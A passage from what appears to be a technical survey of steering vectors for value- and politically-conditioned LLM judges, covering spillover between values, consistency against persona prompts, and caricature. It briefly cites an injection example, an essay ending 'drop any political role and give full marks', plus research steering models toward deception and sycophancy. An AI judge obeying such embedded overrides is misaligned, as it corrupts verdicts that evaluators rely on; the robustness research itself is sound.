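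Abootorabi and colleagues also steered toward each value and tested the model on the other 19. With vectors derived from activations, the effect tended to shrink with distance around the circle of values. The rank correlation between closeness and effect was 0.33–0.83 on Qwen and 0.43–0.99 on Llama. For the other vectors, it was 0.08–0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama. Steering toward tradition by mean difference should therefore help conformity more than self-direction. The researchers first subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average gain, so opposing values did worse than average but did not necessarily decline.

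These were base models, while most judges are instruction-tuned. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.24 for the mean difference. A steered judge may therefore preserve the relations between values less well than the main results suggest.

### Choosing the strengths together

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) used the G⁻¹ formula to reduce spillover in answers to climate questions. They built vectors for four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine similarities between the mean-difference vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. Much of the overlap came from a component common to all four, which the researchers interpret as a general tendency to be opinionated.

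They steered toward one value at a time. An unsteered judge, DeepSeek-Chat, compared each answer with an unsteered answer to the same question and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value. The net effect is the steered answer's win rate on the target value minus its average win rate on the other three. The results for 200 questions, in percent, were:

| Method | Target | Other values | Net effect |
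|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vectors, uncorrected | 55.2 | 49.4 | 5.9 |
| Mean-difference vectors, strengths chosen together | 56.8 | 42.9 | 14.0 |
| Probe directions, uncorrected | 55.5 | 49.7 | 5.8 |
| A different layer for each value | 50.6 | 49.1 | 1.5 |

For example, the model was asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. When steered toward accuracy without the correction, it wrote about cost savings and property value. With the correction, it told the tenant to photograph the walls and measure the insulation.

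The correction hardly changed emphasis on the target. Most of the gain came from suppressing the other values, whose win rate fell well below 50%, the level that would mean no change. This suppression counts as success under the measure, but a stakeholder who asked for more social justice didn't necessarily ask for less accuracy. Short answers may also exaggerate the effect, since space given to one value leaves less for others, a limit that doesn't apply to a judge's score.

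Human annotators compared answers for 240 of the same items, and their choices showed a different pattern. On the target value, they chose the steered answer 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. On the other values, they chose it 14% of the time with the correction and 12% without it. These results support the claim that the correction improves control, but they suggest it does so more by strengthening the effect on the target value than by reducing spillover onto other values. The annotators could also declare a tie, and these rates don't distinguish ties from a preference for the unsteered answer.

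Some of the corrected method's gain may come from stronger steering. Based on the reported cosines, its vector for social justice is about 2.2 times as long as the uncorrected one, unless the researchers rescaled it. The extra length could matter because uncorrected steering also became more specific as its strength increased. In a test on 20 questions, its net effect rose from −0.6 at strength 15 to 11.7 at strength 45. The corrected method had a higher net effect at every strength, rising from 6.7 to 32.7, but comparing vectors of equal length would be more convincing.

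The benefit was smaller on other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the net effect rose from 2.5 to 7.2. The paper reports two sets of results for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best corrected method reached 6.0 in one and 4.0 in the other. With eight values on the 3B model, uncorrected steering raised the other values more than the target (−3.5), while the corrected version still favoured the target (9.0).

Instructing the 3B model to emphasise the value, without steering, gave a net effect of 16.9, statistically indistinguishable from the 14.0 for the corrected vectors. On a subset of 100 questions, combining the instruction with corrected steering at half strength gave 27.7, compared with 17.1 for the instruction alone and 12.9 for steering alone.

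### When the overlap is real

Pan and colleagues distinguish a genuine relation between values from leakage, which is overlap between vectors that doesn't reflect such a relation. Someone who wants two related values to rise together can request both. But the correction worked badly for the most closely related pair, social justice and duties to future generations, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.87. When the researchers requested equal amounts of both, the net effect was 3.5 with the correction and 15.5 without it.

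This may follow from the formula, because both requested vectors also overlap with the one for technology and economics. By a rough calculation from the reported cosines, the corrected push subtracts more of that third vector than it adds of either requested one, which removes much of what the two requested values have in common. Across five mixed requests, the correction raised the average net effect from −2.6 to 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

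They propose a softer correction, (G + βI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and a larger β leaves more of the overlap in place. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B toward one value at a time on 20 questions, the full correction gave the best result, although softer versions did better at higher strengths. They have not tested whether softening helps when combining closely related values. A simpler option would be to subtract only the average of all the value vectors, as Abootorabi and colleagues did before measuring similarity. This would remove a general tendency to be opinionated while keeping tradition closer to conformity than to self-direction.

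### Isolating one value in the examples

Overlap can also come from the examples used to build the vectors. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) used workplace dilemmas that each involve several of 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation. They first contrasted answers that respected all of a dilemma's values with answers that violated them all. The resulting vectors were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94, because different values shared many examples.

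Their alternative has the model answer each dilemma twice, once with a prompt that lists all the relevant values and once with a prompt that leaves one out, such as confidentiality. The researchers kept a pair only if a judge found that the first answer complied with confidentiality, the second did not, and both complied with at least half of the other values. This left between 384 and 803 of about 3,000 candidate pairs per model. The average absolute cosine fell to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B but only to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

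An unsteered judge then checked how often the steered models' answers complied with every relevant value, over 800 new dilemmas:

| Method | Qwen | Mistral | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| Values listed in the prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| VIAS steering | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| All-values steering and prompt | 67.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
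| VIAS steering and prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

Combining VIAS with a prompt worked best on every model, but its advantage over the prompt alone was not significant on Qwen (p = 0.108) or Mistral (p = 0.054).

These scores don't show that the vectors control separate values, because the VIAS rows use one combined vector for every dilemma. When Mittal and colleagues used only the vectors for the values relevant to each dilemma, with a different weighting, compliance was lower on all three models. When they steered toward single values, compliance with the target value fell on average on Qwen and Mistral. On Phi it rose, but by less than half as much as compliance with the other values changed. Vectors can therefore be almost at right angles without giving independent control, so spillover needs to be measured in behaviour rather than inferred from low cosines.

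### Steering fewer values at a time

An activation can be changed only so much before the output suffers, so adding more steering vectors limits how strong each one can be, even when they don't overlap. If four vectors are at right angles and each is 15% as long as the activation, their sum is 30% as long, which may be enough to damage the output. Averaging them keeps the total change small but gives each value only a quarter of its strength.

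Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this with 36 traits of writing style, such as sarcasm, rhyme and formal tone. They combined up to four vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by orthogonalising them, adding each at a different layer, or averaging them in one of two ways. With all four methods, the traits became much less noticeable as the number of vectors grew. Stronger settings made the traits more noticeable but the text less coherent, and no single setting worked in every case. The study tested style rather than values. Incoherence is also easy to spot in prose, whereas a judge that returns only a number could deteriorate in the same way without any visible sign.

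A large value system may therefore work better if only part of it is active at once. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, selected two values for each request for advice. A survey of 959 Americans measured how much each person cared about each of 19 Schwartz values, relative to their own average. For every request, a language model rated each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplied each rating by the person's score and kept the two values with the highest products. For example, if someone scores 1.2 on tradition, 0.8 on security and −0.5 on self-direction, and the relevance ratings are 0.5, 1 and 1, the products are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.5, so the method steers the model toward security and tradition. Steering with more than two vectors diluted each one's effect and risked making the text less coherent.

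The evaluation used 152 of the survey profiles, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Answers matched people's profiles better when the prompt named only the selected values than when it described the whole profile, listed the person's demographics or contained no personal information. Adding steering to the selected-values prompt improved the match further, but adding a small fine-tuned component for each value improved it more. Values such as power and achievement were the hardest to strengthen.

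The demographic baseline included political affiliation, so its lower score suggests that party affiliation is a poor proxy for a person's values. But the comparison favours the value-based methods, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored the answers against the same profiles those methods received. The full-profile prompt is a fairer baseline, and outscoring it suggests that selecting relevant values helps.

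*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) picks the six values most relevant to a question from a pool of 31 and steers a separate response toward each, instead of adding vectors. A second model then combines the responses into one answer, selects the one that fits a requested value, or estimates how a population would answer.

On a healthcare benchmark, coverage was the share of relevant values that appeared in the combined answer. VISPA had the highest coverage with five of the seven models that did the combining. On LLaMA2-7B it covered 35.9%, compared with 23.1% for Ethos, which uses persona prompts, and 15.4% for ModPlural, which uses several fine-tuned models. The unmodified model covered 20.8%. Ethos had higher coverage than VISPA on both Qwen2.5 models, with 44.3% against 36.5% on the smaller one. On general benchmarks with LLaMA2-13B, VISPA and Ethos were almost tied on coverage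 and on following a requested value, but VISPA came closer to the distribution of human survey answers (a distance of 0.25 against 0.38, where 0 is a perfect match). The systems differ in more than steering, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the steering vectors.

The same design would suit a judge. One model could score an essay several times, steered toward a different value each time, and a formula could combine the scores using the weights in a profile. The vectors would not interfere with one another, and anyone could see how much each value contributed. The method would need one run per value, however, and spillover could remain within each run, since a vector for tradition may shift the judge's stance on security even when applied alone.

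### What a judge with a value profile would need

A judge would need weights that come from people, such as survey scores for the readers it is meant to represent. Its vectors should cover political values as well as moral ones, because moral vectors transferred poorly to ideology. The judge would also need to tell which values a text engages and, unlike an adviser, respond to the side the text takes on each one. For example, an essay on immigration may support security and oppose tolerance.

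Setting the steering strength to 0.7 for tradition and 0.3 for security specifies how far the activation moves along each vector, but it doesn't guarantee that tradition will count for 70% of the verdict. Pan and colleagues don't claim that similar sets of weights produce reliably different answers. The best test would use texts in which two values conflict, because a judge can correctly rate texts that satisfy both values whatever weights it uses.

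Spillover in verdicts could be measured by extending the earlier regression to several values:

yᵢ = uᵢ + Σₖ αₖ (bₖ + Σⱼ cₖⱼ sᵢⱼ) + error

Here sᵢⱼ measures how far text i opposes or supports value j, on a scale from −1 to 1. bₖ is the calibration shift caused by steering value k, and cₖⱼ measures how much that steering raises the scores of texts that support value j. cₖⱼ should be positive when k = j, and the other entries measure how steering one value changes the judge's treatment of another.

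Whether those other entries are errors depends on the people the judge represents. Researchers could fit the same formula to human readers' scores, with each reader's survey scores in place of the steering strengths. The units would differ, but the patterns could be compared. If readers who care more about tradition also give higher scores to texts that support security, a judge steered toward tradition should do the same to represent them accurately, and correcting for this effect would make the judge less accurate.

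## Whether steered judges are more consistent than prompted ones

A judge given a conservative perspective should keep it when someone rewords the instructions, changes the topic or asks for a label instead of a score. Steering might make a judge more consistent than prompting does, because it adds the same vector regardless of the prompt, but none of the studies reviewed here compares a politically steered judge with a prompted one. The closest comparisons use models that write text or answer questionnaires. In most of them, a persona prompt works better than a simple steering vector, but steering trained to imitate a prompt can match or beat the prompt.

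### Measuring consistency

The simplest test is to run a judge twice on the same text with the same prompt. If the judge picks essay A with probability p, the two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the close call in the earlier example, where steering lowered p from 60% to 45%, the chance of agreement is about 50% before and after. For the clear case, it is 90% before steering and 85% after. The test therefore mostly measures how close the decisions are. It is uninformative for a judge that always returns its most likely verdict, because the two runs will always agree.

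A better test changes the wording. Researchers write several versions of the instruction, run the judge with each, and compare the verdicts pair by pair. Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two versions of a judge each label 30% of the texts harmful and agree on 90% of them. They would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%, so κ = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76. A steered judge has no persona instruction to reword, so the equivalent test is to rebuild its vector from different examples and see whether the verdicts change.

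To measure consistency across topics, researchers would estimate b₂ from the earlier regression separately for taxes, abortion and so on, then check whether the estimates vary more than sampling error would explain. Here b₂ measures how much more a judge raises the scores of conservative texts than of liberal ones. The same regression works for a prompted judge if α is 1 with the persona prompt and 0 without it. Some variation is fine, because real conservatives care more about some topics than others. If b₂ changes sign on a topic, the judge has probably lost the perspective on that topic.

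The judge scores a set of texts, labels them and compares them in pairs, and a rank correlation shows whether these three answer formats put the texts in the same order. Reversing the scale or swapping the order of each pair should not change the judge's verdicts.

The remaining test changes only what a text reveals about its author. Researchers have the judge score an essay once with "as a lifelong Democrat" added and once with "as a lifelong Republican", then subtract one score from the other. Real partisans also react to such labels, so the right difference may not be zero. But a judge that shifts toward whatever view the author states doesn't have a stable perspective.

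All these comparisons require judges with equally strong perspectives. A vector too weak to change anything leaves the judge with its default view, which it may hold very consistently.

### How consistent persona prompts are

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for politically prompted judges. The researchers had six open models answer the Political Compass questionnaire as each of 200,000 synthetic personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. They then selected 100 personas from each extreme corner of the compass and had the models adopt them to judge whether posts and memes were hateful.

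Accuracy on 10,000 statements changed little for five of the six models. The three text-only models scored 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points higher than they did without a persona. Of the three models that also read images, two lost about a point or less, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

The agreement between personas is more informative. The table gives the average κ for pairs of personas from the same corner of the compass and for pairs from different corners. The political posts are 688 Reddit comments, all abusive toward a political group.

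| Model | General hate speech: same corner | General hate speech: different corners | Political abuse: same corner | Political abuse: different corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Two personas from the same corner share a political outlook but may differ in everything else, including occupation and interests. Comparing their judgments is therefore a stricter test of consistency than rewording a single persona, which would probably give higher agreement. On political abuse, agreement between same-corner personas ranges from 0.58 to 0.65, a useful benchmark for a steered judge.

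Civelli and colleagues conclude that agreement within an ideology grows with model size. That holds for general hate speech, but on political abuse, agreement within an ideology was lower in the 70B Llama model than in the 8B one. Agreement between ideologies was lower still, so the larger model separated them more sharply.

Agreement among personas with the same ideology doesn't prove that the judges have a perspective. In Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas flagged more abuse than right-wing ones, both when the targets were liberals (66% against 48%) and when they were Republicans (51% against 41%). A shared strictness would be enough to make left-wing personas agree with one another. In the regression, this difference in strictness is mostly b₁, the calibration shift.

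The two larger text models showed something closer to b₂. In Llama-3.1-70B, left-wing personas flagged 70% of the abuse aimed at liberals and 56% of the abuse aimed at Republicans, while right-wing personas flagged 51% and 68%. Civelli and colleagues describe this as defending one's own side while playing down harm to opponents. They report no results for these posts without a persona, so the personas might only be flagging more abuse of their own side, or only flagging less abuse of the other.

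Prompted judges are also fairly stable outside politics. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had six models judge how relevant documents were to search queries while playing five roles, including an expert in the query's subject, a checker of evidence and a deliberate contrarian. Most verdicts stayed close to those of a standard judge, and the differences were mainly in strictness or in how much evidence the judge required from a document. The resulting rankings of search systems were also stable with the larger models, but smaller models were less stable.

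The personas for three of the roles came from two collections, one of broad character sketches and one of detailed lists of professional skills. The choice of collection mattered less than the role or the size of the model. This is mild evidence that capable judges respond more to a persona prompt's meaning than to its wording. But these roles changed few verdicts to begin with, which makes similar results from the two collections less surprising.

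### The case for each method

A persona instruction affects later words only through attention, so its influence can vary as the model reads. Steering adds the same vector at every token. It also requires no persona instruction that the judged text could contradict. *Steer Like the LLM* notes that prompts are vulnerable to injection, in which text in the input overrides the original instructions. An essay ending with "drop any political role and give full marks" might override a prompted judge's persona, but a steering vector would still be active after the judge had read it.

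Applying the same steering vector at the same strength doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, because it can reverse a close call and leave a clear one unchanged. Steering also still depends partly on wording, because someone has to write or choose the examples used to compute the vector.

The main argument for prompting is that a prompt can affect each text differently. *Steer Like the LLM* found that persona prompts change a model's activations a lot at some tokens and very little at others. A prompt is also easy to audit. Someone who objects to a judge's version of conservatism can read the instruction and propose a better one, which they can't do with a steering vector of 4,096 numbers. And prompts work on closed commercial models, which include most of the strongest judges.

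In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) show how extensive a prompt's effects can be. They told Llama-3.1-8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, asked it about 9,493 common words, and recorded its activations at layer 24 of 32. They then placed each word on 33 scales, such as good–bad and soft–hard, built from pairs of opposite words.

Without a persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" (correlation 0.02). Under the liberal prompt, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), while under the conservative prompt, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). Other relations also changed. For example, "hard" became more closely associated with "strong" and "good" under the conservative prompt. The changes were similar across eight models from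 four families, and they resembled the differences between word representations trained separately on liberal and conservative media, with an average correlation of 0.64.

A constant vector shifts every activation equally, so it can't move concepts relative to each other at the layer where it's added. Suppose "church" and "union" both score 1 on a good–bad scale. A conservative prompt might raise "church" to 2 and lower "union" to 0. A constant vector can only raise or lower both by the same amount, until later layers respond to it and may move them apart.

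Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes, without a persona prompt, to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them under each political prompt. The probes remained mostly accurate on uncontroversial facts. On disputed topics such as election integrity and climate change, they mostly classified claims that liberals typically endorse as true under the liberal prompt and untrue under the conservative one. A partisan judge needs something like this selectivity, since its perspective should change how it treats contested claims but not ordinary facts.

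They argue for a contrast between prompts and vectors but did not test a persona vector in the same way. *Steer Like the LLM* gives a reason to doubt that the contrast is absolute. Single-layer steering made activations at the steered layer less like those of a prompted model than no steering did, but activations in later layers became more like them. Later layers apparently turn part of a uniform change into a more selective one. Repeating the word measurements a few layers after adding a political vector would show how much of the reorganisation steering can produce.

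The same study offers a reason for caution about combining steering with persona prompts. When Kozlowski and colleagues steered along one scale, such as soft–hard, the side effects on other scales depended on the persona assigned in the prompt. Someone who measures a vector's side effects in a judge without a persona prompt would have to measure them again after adding one.

### Comparisons in generated text

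Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. For steering, they built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and added it at layer 15. For prompting, they told the model who it was. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
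|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as vegan advocates and pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A political perspective needs both, since a model that becomes sterner still can't argue as a conservative unless it knows what conservatives think about Medicare. The social types, such as religious people and vegans, are probably the closest match to political perspectives, and prompting worked far better than steering on them. Missing knowledge may matter less for a judge than for a writer, because the essay already contains the arguments and the judge only has to react to them.

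The steered answers were also much less relevant and coherent on average, but the averages cover all trials. If those include steering strengths well above the best one, the averages exaggerate how much steering reduces quality. *Steer Like the LLM* makes a fair comparison by adjusting the strength of each steering method until the steered text is as coherent as the prompted text, then measuring how strongly the text shows the trait. The table gives average trait scores out of 100 for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas.

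| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

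For the trained versions, the researchers recorded how a persona prompt changed the model's activations and fitted the steering to reproduce those changes. The variable versions also learned to set the steering strength at each token based on that token's activation.

The standard method, which adds a mean-difference vector at one layer, did far worse than prompting on every model. Letting the strength vary by token helped a good deal when steering one layer, but made little difference when steering all layers. Using the same strength for every token is therefore neither a fatal weakness nor a clear advantage. How researchers estimate the vectors and how many layers they steer seem to matter more.

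The trained steering depends on a prompt, because it learns from the model's successful responses to one. The study also compared trained steering at all layers with rewording the prompt. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, steering matched the original prompt's activations more closely than an equivalent prompt with different wording did. Rewording a persona prompt evidently changes the model's activations noticeably, but the study examined text generation, not judging, so it doesn't show whether rewording also changes verdicts.

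### Comparisons on questionnaires

Answering a questionnaire is closer to judging than writing an essay is, because the model must choose from a fixed set of answers. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compares six open models' answers to a 30-item moral questionnaire with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Three models failed an attention check based on two control questions, so the main comparison uses the other three.

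Adding a short description of a typical Norwegian survey respondent reduced those models' distance from the Norwegian average by 44%, 62% and 77%, using a squared distance that accounts for how much people vary. Steering mostly moved the models further from that average. On the two Qwen models, a vector for loyalty made the scores for all five moral foundations nearly identical, within 0.13 points of one another on a scale from 6 to 36. In Qwen3-14B, the vectors for two broader groups of values raised the distance from 9.0 to 31.5 for one and 38.4 for the other.

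The one exception was steering Gemma 4 away from loyalty, which cut its distance from 5.42 to 1.87. But the loyalty score rose slightly, and the five scores moved closer together. Gemma had started with much higher scores for care and fairness than the Norwegians, so flattening its profile happened to bring it closer to theirs.

This is a weak test of steering. Andersen and Dichas computed each vector from a single pair of sentences and used the same layer and strength for every model. They chose the strength using NorMistral-7B, one of the models that failed the attention check. The results show that a crude vector can destroy the differences between answers, which would also ruin a judge, but they are little evidence of how a more carefully built vector would perform.

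The study's evidence on answer formats is more useful. Without any steering or persona prompt, reversing the rating scale roughly halved the distance from the Norwegian average for Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's estimated probability of passing the attention check from 99% to 30%, which suggests the model was responding more to the numbers than to their labels. Adding the Norwegian persona raised that probability to about 98% on the reversed scale. A persona prompt can thus make a model more consistent across formats as well as change its views. Steering might do the same, but the researchers did not test it on the reversed scale.

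The closest match to the political question is Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*. They used two-option political questions on 12 topics, with 126 for testing and 874 for building vectors. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered with no persona, as a liberal or as a conservative, and with or without an argument for one side in the prompt. The researchers scored consistency as

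consistency = 1 − 4 × variance

with liberal answers coded as 1 and conservative answers as 0. If a share p of the answers are liberal, the variance is p(1 − p) and the score works out to (2p − 1)². It is 1 when every answer falls on the same side and 0 when they split evenly. The scores appear to pool all the questions in a condition, which makes them a measure of consistency across topics and arguments, not of repetition.

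| Persona prompt | No argument (Gemma / Llama) | Liberal argument (Gemma / Llama) | Conservative argument (Gemma / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Liberal | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Conservative | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.28 |

Without an argument, both models played a liberal with perfect consistency, and Llama still did so after a liberal argument. The conservative persona was less stable, and a liberal argument left its answers close to an even split. This is worrying for prompted judges, because a judge told to be conservative and then given a persuasive liberal essay is in much the same position, although it has to evaluate the essay rather than answer the question itself.

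Kabir and colleagues then steered the models toward conservative answers with a mean-difference vector and a vector built from selected internal features. Gemma's answers became steadily more conservative as the strength rose, and it almost never refused. The main effect on Llama was more frequent refusals. The researchers attribute this to Llama having a more limited representation of politics. Part of their evidence is that Gemma also began to refuse when they removed 71 political features from its activations. They do not report removing 71 unrelated features for comparison, so general damage to the model could explain some of those refusals.

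Steered judges still changed their answers when given different arguments. At a steering strength of 1, chance-corrected agreement across arguments appears to have stayed below about 0.3 on every topic, judging by the scales of the published plots. Agreement was much higher with persona prompts on some topics, such as tax policy for Gemma. However, the comparison is unfair to steering because the persona prompt, which described a full set of conservative principles, had a much stronger effect. At a steering strength of 1, Gemma still gave the liberal answer about half the time, so many of its decisions must have been close enough for any argument to change. A fair test would increase the steering until both methods produced the same share of conservative answers, then add the arguments.

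These comparisons give no reason to expect a judge steered with a simple vector to be more consistent than a prompted one. Trained steering across many layers might make a judge more consistent, since it can produce a persona as strong as a prompt does without an instruction in the context. So far, the evidence that it can match a prompt's strength comes only from personality traits in generated text.

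### What makes a vector unreliable

Some steering vectors work much more reliably than others. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues had found by 2024 that the same vector could have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, and that some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

Besides the agreement among example pairs described earlier, Braun tested another warning sign, which is how well the vector separates examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. The measure, called d′, takes the position of each example along the vector and divides the gap between the two groups by their spread:

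d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(½(variance₁ + variance₂))

Two groups that are 2 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, have a d′ of 4 and barely overlap, while two groups that are 4 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 4, have a d′ of 1 and overlap heavily. Behaviours with a higher d′ responded more reliably to steering.

Bas and Novak seem to contradict this, because the gap between their positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.05 over the 50 behaviours). But they did not divide the gap by the spread, and in the example above the pair with the larger gap is the worse one. They also describe the gap as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another. Braun's measure is better to check before steering a judge.

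The number of examples also matters. Braun found that for most behaviours, about 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. Bas and Novak found that, for a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before the answers deteriorated. The Norwegian study used single pairs, which is far fewer and leaves no way to check whether examples agree.

Braun also compared seven ways of wording the examples, with or without an explicit instruction, sample answers, or the final answer already filled in. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, yet they worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. Individual verdicts could still differ, because two conservative vectors could shift a judge's scores by the same amount overall while raising the scores of different essays. Computing κ between judges steered with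 the two vectors would show whether this happens. Braun's study did not make this comparison because it concerned a model's own answers.

### When the author's opinion shows

Chat models tend to agree with whatever view a user states, which could pull a judge away from its assigned perspective. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tried to reduce this tendency in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B by adding vectors that had been built for other purposes and represented roles such as Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. The models chose between two answers to a philosophical question after a user had stated a preference for one of them.

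The outcome was the margin between the answer the user favoured and the other answer. On average, the three role vectors reduced this margin 68% as much as a purpose-built vector did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. Before steering, Gemma agreed with the user about 60% of the time, and the Skeptic vector lowered that by nearly 10 percentage points. Qwen steered with the Skeptic or Judge vector still answered correctly on all 16 simple factual claims, so steering had not just made it disagree regardless of the facts.

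The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Qwen. Random vectors of the same strength barely affected Gemma, but they made Qwen less agreeable too, and the effects of Qwen's role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. A role's name also did not reliably predict its effect. Steering toward Scientist or Contrarian made Gemma less agreeable, but Qwen became less agreeable only when steered away from those roles.

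If a general role can change how much a model defers to the user, a political vector might too. A conservative vector that made a judge less deferential would lower its scores for both liberal and conservative essays that state their author's politics. Kelkar and colleagues did not compare their vectors with a prompt telling the model to be sceptical, so their study can't show which method makes a model less swayed by a stated opinion. Their vectors would be useful controls in a political experiment because they can change deference without being about politics.

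### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could use about 600 short arguments, 50 on each of 12 topics, with people from both parties rating their slant. The texts for each side should be similar in quality and length. One group of judges would receive ten wordings of a conservative persona prompt. A second would use ten mean-difference vectors, each built from its own set of at least 150 example pairs, and a third would use ten versions of trained steering at all layers. The experiment would also need liberal versions of the prompts, vectors and trained steering, since several of the models discussed here were much less stable when playing a conservative.

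Before comparing the methods, researchers would adjust the steering strengths on a separate set of texts until the average b₂ matched that of the prompts. If no strengths achieved this without producing invalid or constant verdicts, that would itself be a result. They would also include an unsteered judge, a harshness vector, a Skeptic vector, and a non-political prompt of the same length as the persona prompts.

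Each judge would then score the texts, label them and compare them in pairs, with each text's author presented once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. The main results would be the agreement (κ) among the ten versions of each method and the variation in b₂ across topics, formats and author labels. Some texts should contain an instruction to abandon any political role, because steering's theoretical advantage over prompting is clearest in that case.

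Testing 600 items in each of three formats, with two author labels and ten versions, would produce 36,000 verdicts for each method and perspective. Civelli and colleagues collected about 275,000 verdicts on political abuse from each of their text models in 25 minutes to two hours, using one or two graphics processors. Computing time is therefore no obstacle, and most of the cost would come from writing and rating the texts.

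Steering would be worth the extra work if steered judges agreed with one another more than prompted judges did at the same b₂, while still matching real partisans and telling good arguments from bad. If the two methods tied, prompting would be better because people can read a prompt and use it with any model.

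## Whether steering produces a caricature

A judge can apply an assigned perspective very consistently and still exaggerate it. For example, a judge steered toward conservative views might give top marks to every essay against gun control, which few conservative readers would do. There are no human ratings to compare with a politically steered judge's, so the closest evidence comes from steered prose, steered vote predictions and prompted judges.

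### Exaggeration and loss of variety

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed an early measure of caricature in language models' imitations of people. It uses an older definition, in which a caricature singles out its subject and exaggerates the subject's distinctive features. GPT-4 wrote forum posts and interview answers as 15 kinds of person, including a conservative, a liberal and a plain "person". To measure whether a persona was singled out, the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell its texts from the plain person's. To measure exaggeration, they scored each text from 0, if it resembled what the plain person wrote about the topic, to 1, if it resembled what the persona wrote when given no topic.

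The classifier distinguished every persona with better than chance accuracy. The conservative persona was among the most exaggerated in both settings, while the personas of men and women were among the least. General, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific or disputed ones.

This measure compares a model's text only with other text from the same model, so it can't show whether real conservatives write that way. A judge's verdicts are easier to compare with people's, because people can score the same texts. For a judge, caricature can therefore be measured as exaggeration, where the judge departs from the default further than the group does, or as loss of variety, where its scores for a text differ less than the group members' scores do. Cheng and colleagues treat loss of variety as a harm that caricature causes, not as part of its definition.

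Suppose readers rate an essay on a slider from 1 to 5, and the default mean rating is 3.0. Conservative readers average 3.8, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The steered judge averages 4.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3 over many runs.

exaggeration = (4.7 − 3.0) / (3.8 − 3.0) ≈ 2.1

variety kept = 0.3 / 1.1 ≈ 0.27

A faithful judge would score 1 on both measures. This judge's scores move in the right direction but about twice as far as they should, and they lose most of the disagreement among readers. The overshoot contributes to that loss, because scores that average 4.7 on this scale can't have a standard deviation above 1.05.

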